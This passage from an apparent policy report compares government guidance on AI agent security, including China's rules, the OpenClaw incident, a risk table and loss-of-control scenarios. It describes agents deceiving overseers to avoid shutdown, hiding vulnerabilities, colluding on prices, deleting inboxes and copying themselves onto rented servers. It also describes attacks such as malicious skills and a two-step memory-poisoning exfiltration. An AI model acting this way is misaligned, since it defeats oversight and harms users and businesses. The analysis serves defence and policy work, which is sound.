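The other 28 items mostly promote agents. Nineteen describe fields where officials want agents used, from crop advice and power grids to court paperwork. Others call for agent software stores, public competitions for customised products and help for companies that sell abroad. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* cites the lawyer Wang Xinrui's view that the document is aimed at governments, state-owned companies and large platforms, which need rules before they can run pilots and build infrastructure.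 On that reading, the safety items are partly meant to help hesitant institutions adopt agents. A hospital director, for example, may be more willing to approve a pilot if an official document sets out who must test the agent.

Some of the uses are in tension with the safety items. Item 5 is meant to protect people from emotional dependence, while item 28 encourages agents for "emotional counseling". Item 28 also includes agents for "public opinion guidance", which in China usually means steering online discussion in the direction the Party wants. An agent that influences what people believe can therefore be treated as a risk or as an approved product, depending on whose values it spreads.

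Domestic standards are a large part of the plan. Officials want companies to adopt China's own protocol for connecting agents, and they are exploring a platform on which agents would register. They also want a bigger Chinese role in international standards. Officials want open-source developers to make agents work with open-source chips and operating systems, and Geopolitechs links this to a wish to avoid depending on foreign technology. Wang adds the more practical reason that central coordination saves companies from duplicating each other's work.

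China also combined security and industrial policy when its foreign-investment review office blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. The decision came just over two weeks before the Implementation Opinions appeared. China Policy takes it as a sign that Beijing now regards agents as a strategically sensitive industry. Reviews of this kind protect national assets and have little to do with whether a company's agents are safe for users.

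### What took effect in July 2026

The Implementation Opinions contain no date of entry into force and no fines, and Morrison Foerster describes them as a policy framework. Some industry notes wrongly state that they became enforceable on 15 July 2026. The rules that took effect that day were the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services, as Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) confirms.

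The two documents are easy to confuse because the Cyberspace Administration helped to issue both and both deal with emotional dependence. The Interim Measures, however, apply to services that simulate a human personality or offer sustained emotional contact. According to Legal 500, providers of these services must make clear that the user is talking to AI, guard against emotional dependence, protect children and other vulnerable people, and avoid manipulation. These duties have been binding on companies that sell companion agents since 15 July, but they do not cover agents that process invoices.

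Other binding rules can also apply to agents. Since March 2026 organisations have had to submit most AI work to an internal ethics committee, and highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings may also need a review by outside experts. Companies that misread the status of the Implementation Opinions might rush to comply with a policy that gives them no precise duties. Others might learn that the policy isn't binding and overlook these other rules.

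### TC260's guide, from assessment to removal

The most practical Chinese document on agents grew out of alarm about OpenClaw. On 31 March 2026 TC260 published a draft guide for open-source agents of that type and, according to Digital Policy Alert, allowed about two weeks for comments. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) notes that the draft excluded commercial systems. The final version, released on 1 July, covers "intelligent agents" in general. According to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, it is for both individuals and organisations and is meant to support compliance with existing laws on cyber security, data and personal information.

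MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) sets out the main demands of the final guide at each stage. More detail is available for the March draft, which Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks* (2026) summarises. Put together, they would work for an invoice agent roughly as follows:

1. **Assessment.** The company assesses the agent's security before anybody uses it. It might ask what a hidden instruction could do once the agent has access to the bank.
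2. **Preparation.** The company hardens the system, which means closing its weak points. The draft recommends encrypting stored passwords and keys, taking updates only from official channels, and using only plug-ins from an approved list.
3. **Deployment.** The company sets strict permissions, which stay in force throughout the agent's life. In the draft, TC260 advises individual users to keep the agent off their everyday devices and the public internet, and preferably to run it in a protected cloud environment.
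4. **Use.** Under the draft, a person approves high-risk actions, and users watch for unusual activity and cap the resources an agent can consume. A cap would stop an agent stuck in a loop from running up an enormous bill overnight.
5. **Suspension.** When the company retires the agent, it securely erases all the data. Old invoices and saved notes would otherwise remain for a thief to find. The company should also cancel the agent's keys at the bank, since a copy of a key may survive somewhere else.

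Almost all of the TC260 draft would fit easily into the joint guidance. The draft includes least privilege, logs of what agents do and protection against prompt injection, which the Implementation Opinions don't mention. Freshfields' summary of the draft contains no obvious reference to mainstream values or public opinion. In writing for people who install agents, TC260 seems to treat agents much as the six agencies do, as software with dangerous permissions.

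The draft also has useful advice about "shadow agents", which employees install without permission. A clerk might connect a free agent to the company's inbox, and the company can't limit the permissions of an agent it doesn't know about. TC260 recommended that companies scan their networks for such agents, keep a central register of approved ones and train staff in the risks. For many firms, this is probably more urgent than the finer points of a formal risk assessment.

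### Whether these risks belong together

If a companion app for elderly people can also make payments, a fraudster could plant a false note in its memory so that it tells a lonely user her grandson has a new bank account and needs help. She might approve the transfer because she talks to the app every day and trusts it. The attack combines poisoned data, emotional dependence and fraud. CSA's addendum would deal with the poisoned memory but doesn't specifically cover the user's attachment to the app. The Implementation Opinions cover all three, and the Cyberspace Administration has a role in each.

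The case for this breadth is good where harms combine in one product or become visible only on a national scale. Wang Zhiwei makes a related point about risks that span data security and personal information, for which both rules and technical tools still need work. The case is weaker for unemployment, because a security team can do little about lost jobs, and the ministries that can do more are unlikely to need a cyber security committee to alert them to the problem.

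Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, which also makes it harder to tell which ones matter most to the Party. Sheehan and Singer conclude that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules so far. They don't expect that to change, although they see the framework's attention to weapons and loss of control as a real attempt to prepare for larger dangers. Chinese uses the same word for "safety" and "security", so it is easy to miss that technical and political risks are being grouped together. A "safety" test may measure whether a model resists hackers or whether it avoids a forbidden political subject, and a foreign reader who sees only the total score can't tell which.

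Enforcement gives some evidence of the regulator's priorities. The Cyberspace Administration began a national campaign against unlawful AI applications in April 2026 and opened a public complaints platform in June. Legal 500 lists the campaign's targets as missing registrations, weak security reviews, poor control of training data, missing labels on AI-generated content, and false or harmful information. The list does not include excessive permissions for agents. The campaign began before the Implementation Opinions and the final TC260 guide existed, so its targets may change. For now, a Chinese company with a limited budget has more reason to filter its agent's output than to restrict the agent's permissions.

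Technical advice can be sound even when it comes from a state that censors speech. Encrypting keys, for example, protects a company under any regulator. But some controls serve both security and political surveillance. A detailed record of an agent's actions helps an investigator trace a stolen payment, and it can also show the police what a dissident asked the agent to find. Whether such a record protects users depends on who can read it and what legal limits apply, and technical measures alone don't determine either.

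The objection about industrial aims is less specific to China. IMDA also promotes the industry it advises, and the European Commission wants European models partly for security reasons. China goes further by putting an adoption target of more than 70 per cent and the power to recall unsafe agents in the same programme. Those aims will conflict if a popular domestic agent has a serious flaw, because officials who have promised to spread agents through their sector will have to decide whether to withdraw it.

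## How different agencies responded to the same agent, OpenClaw

In March 2026 Chinese officials responded to OpenClaw, a free agent that had spread quickly through the country despite serious flaws. They reportedly kept it off office computers in government and state firms, and advised everyone else on using it more safely. Agencies in Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore, Thailand and Hong Kong also issued warnings. The agencies found much the same faults, but disagreed about who should still use OpenClaw and under what conditions.

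### What OpenClaw can reach on a user's computer

OpenClaw, first called ClawdBot and then Moltbot, appeared in November 2025. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), which applies Singapore's framework for agents to OpenClaw, describes it as a personal assistant that people message through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or Slack. A user might ask it to draft a report, arrange a meeting or reply to customers. The software usually runs on the user's machine but sends text to an outside model, such as Anthropic's Claude, to work out each step.

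By default, the agent has all the permissions of the account that installs it. If the furniture maker's owner installed OpenClaw to handle invoices, it could open every file the owner can, including the payroll. It could also read the keys and tokens it stores for logging in to email and other services, and an attacker who took over the agent would get those too. Sandboxing prevents much of this, but the user has to turn it on. In a shared Slack channel, the agent may also follow instructions from anyone in the channel, so a temporary worker could ask it for the payroll file.

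Users can extend OpenClaw with "skills", files of instructions and code for particular jobs such as querying a database. They often download skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace where other users upload them, in many cases without rigorous vetting. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that skills have broad access to the local system. A criminal who writes a skill doesn't need to find a flaw in OpenClaw, because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions.

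IMDA attributes OpenClaw's popularity to how much it could do straight after installation, with its access to files, messaging apps, long-term memory and skills. By late January it had gained more than 85,000 GitHub stars in about a week, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). Stars work more like bookmarks than a count of users. Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) reports that the project claimed over three million users by April.

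*China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's major cloud platforms all offered one-click installation of the agent, which people there call "lobster" after its logo. ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026) describes events in three Chinese cities where people could set up agents on the spot. Other people paid strangers to install it for them. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's notice to staff and students, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, warns that a paid installer might leave malware behind.

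### Exposed installations, malicious skills and stolen keys

Many of the early problems had little to do with AI. According to the university's notice, older versions of OpenClaw accepted connections from any internet address by default, rather than only from the same computer. Cui reports that a centre under China's Ministry of Public Security warned that remote access required no authentication and that the software might store keys and chat records unencrypted. Anyone who found such a machine could take the keys without tricking the model.

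Estimates of how many installations were exposed differ about tenfold. *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, by Ross McKerchar, the security chief of the software company Sophos, cites research that found over 30,000, while the Shanghai university gives more than 340,000. The counts probably come from different dates and methods, and neither shows how many machines attackers broke into.

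Criminals began publishing malicious skills almost immediately. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, describes more than 230 that researchers found between 27 January and 1 February. They posed as cryptocurrency trading systems and social media tools, with convincing instructions that led victims to install the malware themselves. IMDA cites scans by Koi Security, which found 341 malicious skills on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. ClawHub then added automatic screening. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that had got past it between February and May, which suggests the screening helped but determined attackers could evade it.

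IMDA also describes a slower attack through the agent's memory. An attacker gets the agent to save a note telling it to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares a financial report. A later email gets it to save a second note, telling it to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Each note looks like a sensible office habit, so a filter that checks them one at a time may pass both. When the user asks for a financial report weeks later, the agent follows both notes and sends the data to the attacker. Restarting the agent doesn't prevent this, because the notes stay in its memory.

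Some failures happened without an attacker. Khaleej Times reports that a security company observed agents taking a dozen potentially dangerous actions, including deleting an email inbox and sharing personal information.

### The count of 111 vulnerabilities

The Hunan provincial government's website reports that China's national vulnerability database, CNNVD, recorded 111 OpenClaw vulnerabilities between 14 and 28 April 2026. AI Spectrum India gives the same number and dates in similar words, so both probably rely on the same announcement.

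The number is still plausible. CNNVD publishes counts for short periods, and Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) describes one covering ten days in late March. IMDA reports that OpenCVE, a separate tracking service, listed over 400 OpenClaw vulnerabilities by late April. If the two databases count roughly the same way, about a quarter of the total would have appeared in those two weeks. That share is high but believable for a program that had suddenly attracted so much scrutiny.

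The 111 OpenClaw weaknesses that the Hunan site reports were recorded within a fortnight, but some may be older, since a database can record in April a flaw that someone found in February. The total also mixes trivial flaws with dangerous ones. OpenCVE rated over 100 of its entries as high in severity and over ten as critical, a rating that means a remote attacker could easily take full control without logging in. A less popular agent might have just as many flaws but a much shorter list, because fewer people have looked for them.

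By September, the security firm Trail of Bits had audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high in severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own post. The developers had fixed all those that needed action. One recurring fault was that the software checked permission for one thing and then did another, or let a long task continue after the user had withdrawn its access. The joint guidance had described almost the same fault in May, in its example of a support agent that kept relying on an old "allow" decision.

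### Who warned whom

Most of the official responses were advice. The table gives the main ones, with the risk that each body named first.

| Date in 2026 | Body | Audience | Risk named first | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably February | BSI, Germany | IT professionals | Malicious skills | Advice, with a recommendation that nobody else use it |
| 10 March | CNCERT, China's emergency response centre | Organisations and individuals | Weak default settings, then prompt injection | Advice |
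| 11 March | China's industry ministry | Office, IT, personal and financial trading users | Vulnerabilities in typical uses | Advice |
| 13 March | Centre under China's Ministry of Public Security | Users in general | Exposure to the public internet | Alert |
| March | Chinese authorities, according to press reports | Government bodies, state firms and possibly major banks | Unclear | Restriction on office devices |
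| 22 April | China's virus emergency centre | Users in general | Malicious skills | Advice |
| 28 May | CSA, Singapore | Individuals and organisations, separately | Unpatched vulnerabilities | Advice |

Six Chinese bodies had issued warnings or advice on OpenClaw by late April. The industry ministry's platform for sharing vulnerability information warned about default settings and weak permission controls before CNCERT published a general alert on 10 March. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026), which reported both warnings, lists CNCERT's main concerns as prompt injection, mistaken actions by the agent, malicious skills and known vulnerabilities. A day later the industry ministry added "six dos and six don'ts", including least privilege and limits on internet exposure, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). On 17 March the Ministry of State Security issued "lobster security guidelines",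 which DIGITIMES's *China reins in OpenClaw surge, flags AI agent security risks* describes as an attempt to cool the hype. TC260 published its draft guide at the end of the month. In April the virus centre warned that some skills silently installed trojans (malware disguised as useful software) and advised users to audit a skill's code and links before using it, according to MLex's *China flags 'OpenClaw' skill packages over malware risk* (2026).

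The evidence for a Chinese ban is weaker. People Matters, a business news site, writes that the authorities reportedly told government agencies and state-owned enterprises in March to avoid installing OpenClaw on office devices. Universitas Gadjah Mada's *OpenClaw Usage Surges, UGM Expert Warns of Data Security Risks* (2026) uses the word "banned" and adds major banks to the list. Both accounts are second-hand. Even if they are right, the measure applied only to certain employers' devices. On 22 March CNCERT and an industry association published guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers, which would make little sense if OpenClaw were banned outright.

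In early February, Germany's BSI issued a technical notice, *WID-SEC-W-2026-0278* (2026), about a flaw in OpenClaw that let an anonymous attacker run any code remotely. A BSI spokesperson quoted in osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines, Urges IT Experts Only to Use OpenClaw* said that only IT professionals who know how to configure and secure servers should use OpenClaw, preferably on a dedicated machine or in a sandbox. The spokesperson especially criticized the open exchange of skills.

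The Dutch and Hong Kong warnings came from privacy regulators. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warned on 12 February of major security risks in agents such as OpenClaw. When members of parliament asked about these risks, the government answered that under existing European law, the AI Act, a model's far-reaching autonomy and ability to work with other software might create systemic risks that its provider would have to reduce (Tweede Kamer (2026)). However, OpenClaw's worst flaws were in the software around the model. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner was concerned about cyber security, personal data and the extensive permissions such tools may request, according to CUHK's *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks*.

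Singapore responded later and in more detail. IMDA's case study came out on 14 May, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) condensed it two weeks later, along with the more general advice in the agency's addendum. CSA tells individuals not to give the agent access to passwords or financial records. It advises organisations to avoid the open-source version in mission-critical systems and to use several agents with narrow tasks instead of one with broad access. If an attacker gets in, CSA advises organisations to rebuild the agent's environment from a clean copy and check its memory.

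### A shared diagnosis

The agencies largely agreed that OpenClaw had too much access and unsafe default settings, and that strangers could too easily get malicious instructions or code into it. The Chinese warnings, as CGTN and Cui summarise them, contain nothing about mainstream values or emotional dependence, although both appear in the Implementation Opinions that followed in May. When writing about a particular program on people's computers, Chinese agencies wrote much like the six agencies behind the joint guidance.

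The agencies also differed in smaller ways. CNCERT treated the agent's own mistakes as a main risk, on a par with malicious skills. CSA did not include them in its five main risks, and IMDA mentioned unintended actions only briefly, as "beyond security". CSA did include memory poisoning among the five, and IMDA gave it its own heading. IMDA also warned that users may unknowingly send confidential files to the model's supplier.

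This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agencies read each other's work and the same research. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) passed on CNCERT's warning within a week. IMDA lists China's March guidelines among its references, and the Chinese company Tencent contributed to the case study. OpenClaw was also an easy case, because it began as a hobby project and almost any security engineer would object to a program that gives strangers remote access without a password. Agencies that agree about OpenClaw could still disagree about a well-secured companion app that makes lonely people dependent on it, or about a frontier model that resists being switched off.

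### Different remedies for different users

The agencies disagreed more about who should use OpenClaw. BSI distinguished users by expertise, which is simple and suits a product that is hard to configure safely. But someone who can secure a server may still be unable to spot a hidden instruction in a web page, and no setting reliably stops the model from following one. The reported Chinese restriction distinguished users by employer. This protects state secrets from employees' experiments with the agent, but a private company with equally sensitive data gets only advice.

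Singapore's guidance limits the use of OpenClaw mainly by task and data. IMDA says of agents that "the aim is not to avoid them" but to use them with clear limits, and it advises individuals against letting OpenClaw handle financial transactions or sensitive personal data. This is the most precise of the three approaches and requires the most of users. Someone who kept the agent on a separate device, away from personal files and payments, would lose much of what made it attractive. IMDA itself describes a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

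The agencies also differed on how much isolation is enough. CNCERT recommended containers, which separate a program from the rest of the computer, and in the later guidelines it accepted dedicated devices, virtual machines or properly isolated containers. IMDA cautions that basic containers or virtual machines may not be enough on their own. It explains that containers share the core of the host's operating system and that an attacker can escape from them. This reasoning applies less well to virtual machines, which normally have their own operating system core.

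CSA's advisory is addressed to the people and organisations that use OpenClaw. In China's March guidelines, CNCERT and its partner also asked cloud providers to assess the agent's security, strengthen the basic protection of the machines they rent out and build in safeguards. This gave the guidelines a practical advantage, because many Chinese users had installed OpenClaw on those machines with one click. Someone who needs one-click installation is unlikely to read an advisory about network ports, but the cloud provider can close the port before the customer logs in.

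## Which risks appear in some frameworks and are missing from others

The agencies that examined OpenClaw found much the same faults in it, but their general frameworks overlap far less. The Implementation Opinions cover children and elderly people who become emotionally dependent on an agent, which the six agencies' joint guidance leaves out. That guidance has a heading for agents that deceive people, which neither ENISA nor IMDA lists as a risk. Most of these gaps arise for reasons such as an agency's legal remit or a decision to cover the subject in another paper, rather than from differences in what governments care about.

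### Thirteen risks in seven documents

In the table, "Category" means that a risk has its own heading or entry in the document's account of risks. "Mentioned" means that the risk comes up only as an example, within a broader entry, or through a remedy. "Absent" means that the document excludes the risk or leaves it out of its account of risks. A dash means that the coding is unsettled, because a summary can show that a document covers a risk but not that it omits one.

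| Risk | Joint guidance | ENISA | BSI with ANSSI | CSA addendum | IMDA framework | TC260 Framework 2.0 | Implementation Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Mentioned | Absent | Category | Mentioned | Mentioned | – | Absent |
| Excess access | Category | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | – | Mentioned |
| False identity | Category | – | Mentioned | – | Mentioned | – | – |
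| Compromised tools and suppliers | Category | Category | Mentioned | – | Mentioned | Mentioned | Category |
| Failures spreading between agents | Category | Absent | – | Mentioned | Category | – | – |
| Deception by an agent | Category | Absent | – | – | Absent | – | – |
| Loss of control | Mentioned | – | Mentioned | – | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Attackers' use of agents | Mentioned | Category | – | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Category |
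| Unclear responsibility | Category | Absent | Mentioned | – | Mentioned | – | Mentioned |
| Forbidden content | Absent | Absent | – | Absent | Absent | – | Category |
| Emotional dependence | Absent | Absent | – | Absent | Absent | – | Mentioned |
| Discrimination | Mentioned | Absent | – | Absent | Category | – | – |
| Dependence on foreign technology | Absent | Mentioned | – | – | Absent | – | Mentioned |

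A dash can mean either that a document omits a risk or that the table doesn't record it. BSI and ANSSI organise their paper around three kinds of attack on a system, so most of the dashes in their column probably mark risks the paper omits. TC260 lists nearly thirty risks, so most of the dashes in its column probably mark risks it does cover, and "Mentioned" there means that it at least mentions the risk.

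### The rows that differ most

Attackers' use of agents is the main subject of ENISA's paper and has its own item in the Implementation Opinions, but CSA explicitly excludes it. The joint guidance comes close to the subject once, when the six agencies warn that criminals may publish malicious agents under names similar to those of legitimate ones. The rest of the guidance covers agents that an organisation runs for itself.

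Prompt injection is probably the best-known attack on agents, yet of the seven documents only the German and French paper makes it a category, under the name "evasion". According to The Decoder, BSI has also covered it in a separate guide that treats agents as especially at risk. The six agencies refer to prompt injection repeatedly, but under other headings, such as weaknesses inherited from language models and malicious exploitation. ENISA omits it because its paper is mostly about flaws in ordinary software. The Implementation Opinions are written largely for ministries and local officials, and TC260 covered prompt injection in its draft guide for people who install agents.

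The six agencies regard AI systems as fundamentally IT systems, so it is surprising that their document has a heading on deception. They say an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, or find a vulnerability and conceal it instead of reporting it. Ordinary software can give false output, but it doesn't do so to avoid being shut down. The agencies still suggest remedies that are familiar to security teams: comparing an agent's reports with the system's own logs, using several independent monitoring systems, and flagging any mismatch between the agent's stated intentions and its behaviour.

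IMDA treats bias as a risk of unfair treatment, while the six agencies treat it mainly as evidence of a fault. IMDA lists "biased or unfair actions" as one of its five types of risk and gives hiring, grants and the choice of suppliers as examples. The six agencies mention that bias can result from poisoned training data and can grow when several agents interact, and they include it with data drift as a warning sign to monitor. Monitoring for drift might not detect an agent that has rejected applicants from one district since its first day.

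Both documents have a category for failures that spread between agents, but IMDA's is broader. The six agencies mostly describe errors and compromised agents that damage their neighbours. IMDA adds cases in which no agent is faulty. For example, a customer support agent may offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks them to protect revenue. Pricing agents at competing companies might watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. Limiting permissions would do little about the pricing case, because those agents' job is to set prices.

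Officials in Brussels and Beijing worry about depending on foreign technology. ENISA reports that people it consulted raised the need for European organisations to have access to AI models and to develop their own. A 2026 paper from the Council of the European Union goes further, objecting that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who gets advanced AI for cyber security. It treats access as a matter of Europe's technological sovereignty and warns against new strategic dependencies. China's Implementation Opinions address dependence through industrial policy, by supporting a domestic protocol and open-source chips. An American company that could be a trusted supplier under the joint guidance could therefore be a strategic weakness under the European and Chinese documents.

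### Three reasons for an absence

A framework may omit a risk because the agency lacks the mandate to cover it. ANSSI's *Security Recommendations for a Generative AI System* (2024) is the clearest example. ANSSI accepts that ethics, privacy, intellectual property and personal data protection matter in designing an AI model, but says they fall outside its expertise and refers readers to other bodies, including the CNIL, France's data protection regulator. A French company therefore still has to deal with privacy, under a different authority.

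ANSSI does cover "exfiltration" attacks, in which someone steals users' data from an AI system, while the CNIL handles cases where the company collected that data without a good reason. ANSSI also sets aside the accuracy of a model's answers, which it treats as a business question that depends on what the model is for. The six agencies count inaccuracy as a security risk, so an invented bank account number would concern them.

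A second reason is that agencies sometimes leave a risk they recognise out of one document. CSA's addendum omits AI-enabled attacks and scams, though a national cyber agency surely regards them as risks. The addendum is written for people who run agents, and they need different advice from people whom agents attack. ENISA made roughly the opposite choice, and says that its recommendations are not an all-inclusive checklist. New Zealand's cyber agency signed the joint guidance in May and covered attackers' use of frontier models in separate papers.

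The third reason is that a state may not consider something a risk. This is the hardest explanation to establish, and political content is the best candidate for it. Chinese officials want agents to follow "mainstream societal values", and the joint guidance contains nothing similar. This is partly because the British centre doesn't regulate speech. But no other British government body is responsible for keeping AI systems in line with the ruling party's values, so the absence also reflects a difference between the states.

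Emotional dependence is a weaker candidate, even though the two rows look almost identical in the table. A cyber agency has little reason to discuss it, and a government might deal with it through consumer protection, health policy or rules for children's services. For example, the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems, although ENISA's paper doesn't discuss the subject.

For these reasons, a reader who finds an apparent gap can first check the document's statement of scope, then the agency's other papers, and then the other bodies and laws in the same country. It is reasonable to suspect that the government doesn't see a risk only if none of these mentions it. Joint documents need extra care, because six agencies from five countries can't easily publish what they don't all accept. That may be why the joint guidance doesn't discuss foreign technology.

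### The procurement agent under each scheme

The frameworks can also give different names to the same event. One example is an attack described in the joint guidance, in which the attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments.

The six agencies use this case to illustrate privilege risk. They first recommend least privilege and a fresh check of each request. They also recommend an approved list of tools and versions, and separate agent roles for reading information, coordinating work and taking actions. Finally, they propose automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This last measure would probably have failed here, because the attacker's payments looked like the agent's normal work.

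ENISA would probably call this an "inside-out" attack, because the attacker arrives through a trusted component. The remedy is to assume that intruders are already inside and find them quickly. This is sensible for malware that searches a network for passwords, but an intruder is harder to find when its only visible act is to have the procurement agent approve a purchase.

ANSSI described a similar route in 2024, in which an attacker takes over a plugin and injects commands when the AI system acts on a business application, for example by inserting malicious code into an email. ANSSI tells organisations to map all external modules, assess how far they trust each one, and require human validation for critical interactions. In their later paper, ANSSI and BSI also recommend that the payment service verify who is making the request. ANSSI's summary of that paper adds that organisations should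 limit the system's access rights. Mapping and assessing modules depends on somebody noticing that a minor tool deserves attention, whereas restricting access rights would limit the damage even if nobody did.

Under CSA's addendum, the break-in would be a classical threat if the attacker used, say, a stolen password. The payments would be rogue actions. CSA's draft recommends following untrusted data through the workflow, which would show that the tool's output can lead to a payment. The company could then put an ordinary program between the two to check each payment against a purchase order. But the company would have to mark the tool as untrusted before the attack, when the tool seemed harmless.

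The case does not fit neatly into any of IMDA's categories. The nearest is "unauthorised actions", which IMDA defines as actions outside an agent's permitted scope or authority. The system permitted these payments, so they were unauthorised only if "authority" means what the company intended to allow. The changed contracts could also count as a data breach, because IMDA includes the manipulation of sensitive data in that category. IMDA's remedy is clearer. It asks organisations to consider, before they deploy an agent, how much it can change and whether they could reverse the changes, and it gives contracts and sales as examples of actions that are hard to undo.

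IMDA's framework gives the example of Dayos, an automation company that scored each type of internal IT request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of tickets without an engineer, including password resets. For another 30 per cent, it diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the repair. It doesn't touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include changes to permissions. If a procurement agent's tasks were sorted this way, it might answer suppliers' questions alone, draft contract changes for review and have no power to approve large payments. An attacker who took over the agent could still send misleading emails, but couldn't use it to approve a large payment.

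*IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary by the technology company LatticeFlow, also includes a rule that an agent's permissions should never exceed those of the person who authorises it. This would help much less if the finance director had authorised the agent than if a junior buyer had, because the director would usually have broader permissions.

TC260's Framework 2.0 would probably class a flaw in the tool as an inherent risk and the criminal's use of it as an application risk. The framework calls for checking outside tools before deployment, and it would probably grade the risk higher if thousands of companies used the same tool. The Implementation Opinions would place the case mainly under item 9, on the supply chain, and partly under item 8, which includes permission management. The proposed warning system might protect other companies, but not the first victim.

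The name matters because it draws attention to a particular remedy. A company that files the incident under "supply chain" may replace the tool but leave the agent's access unchanged, so the next compromised tool does just as much damage. "Excess access" is the more useful diagnosis here because it leads the company to reduce the agent's access, which limits the damage whichever tool fails and requires no special knowledge of the attacker.

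The frameworks differ much more if nobody attacks the procurement agent but it consistently favours large suppliers because its model has learned to associate size with reliability. IMDA names biased vendor selection in procurement as a risk, and LatticeFlow pairs this risk with several remedies, including explanations of the factors behind each recommendation. The six agencies would have the company monitor the agent's output for bias. CSA's addendum leaves fairness out, and ENISA's paper does not cover the problem. Least privilege would not prevent the bias, because the agent uses only the access it needs.

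### What larger comparisons have found

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) identifies 314 distinct risk categories in eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China and 16 company policies. It arranges them in a four-level hierarchy, with the top level divided into system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks.

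The 2024 comparison has 314 categories, so it can catch differences that don't show up in this table's thirteen rows. The "Forbidden content" row, for example, covers both instructions for making a weapon and criticism of a government, so two states could have the same mark there while banning quite different things. But the comparison came out before any of the official guidance on agents in this table, and much of it concerns what a model writes, so it can't show how governments now treat stolen agent identities or a procurement agent with too much access.

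*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery et al., 2024) collects 777 risks from 43 existing research, industry and government frameworks and sorts them into seven domains and 23 subdomains. The average framework covered only 34 per cent of the subdomains, and none covered them all. If most frameworks leave out most kinds of risk, a gap in the table above is a normal result of writing a document for a particular purpose, and doesn't need to be explained by national politics.

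Neither study specifically covers security agencies' advice on agents. The discussion paper by CSA and FAR.AI comes closer, since it surveys existing frameworks for agent security.

### Does the table compare documents or policies?

Tables like this one compare documents rather than what governments do, so a column can't be read as a national attitude. Singapore shows this fairly clearly, because two of the seven columns come from its government. On discrimination, the CSA addendum is marked "Absent" and the IMDA framework "Category". If the table had included only one of them, Singapore would have appeared either indifferent to unfair agents or closely interested in them, depending on which was chosen, even though its policy was the same.

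The marks also depend on how finely the risks are divided. IMDA lists five types of risk, then discusses systemic and multi-agent risks. LatticeFlow divides the same framework into 18 risks and 94 controls, with separate entries for prompt injection and memory poisoning, which IMDA mentions only in passing. Using LatticeFlow's scheme would add categories to the IMDA column. The coding rule also understates IMDA's interest in responsibility. Responsibility is marked only "Mentioned" because it isn't one of the listed risks, but making people accountable is one of the framework's four main parts.

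The gaps in the table also depend on when each framework was published. A table based on TC260's Framework 3.0, which has a long appendix on agents, would probably have fewer gaps in the rows on agents' access and behaviour.

The objection is weaker if the question is what advice an organisation will find. Someone at the furniture maker reads one document, perhaps two, rather than all of Singapore's or Europe's policy, and sets the invoice agent's permissions accordingly. If that document is ENISA's paper, they may not read about prompt injection at all, even though BSI has published a good guide to it.

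## Whether loss of control counts as a security risk

The six agencies' joint guidance treats an agent's unwanted behaviour as a fault that one organisation can contain with access limits and monitoring. It would help a furniture maker make its invoice agent safer, but it doesn't cover an AI system that nobody could switch off. TC260, the EU's code of practice for AI models and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also treat loss of control as a danger to society. Part of the disagreement is over who should deal with such a danger, and part arises because people use "loss of control" for anything from a double payment to human extinction.

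### From a double payment to extinction

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments for *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). It found that their definitions of loss of control conflict. Some cover failures that already happen, while others apply only to superintelligent machines. Apollo therefore extracted 12 concrete scenarios and compared them on two scales: how much harm they do and to how many people, and how hard the harm is to stop once it has begun.

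The mildest group, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic threshold that US agencies use to identify national-level events. Examples include an invoice agent that pays a bill twice and an agent that switches off security updates to avoid a reboot.

"Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. For example, an agent might copy itself onto thousands of rented servers and disrupt payments for weeks while engineers looked for the copies. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

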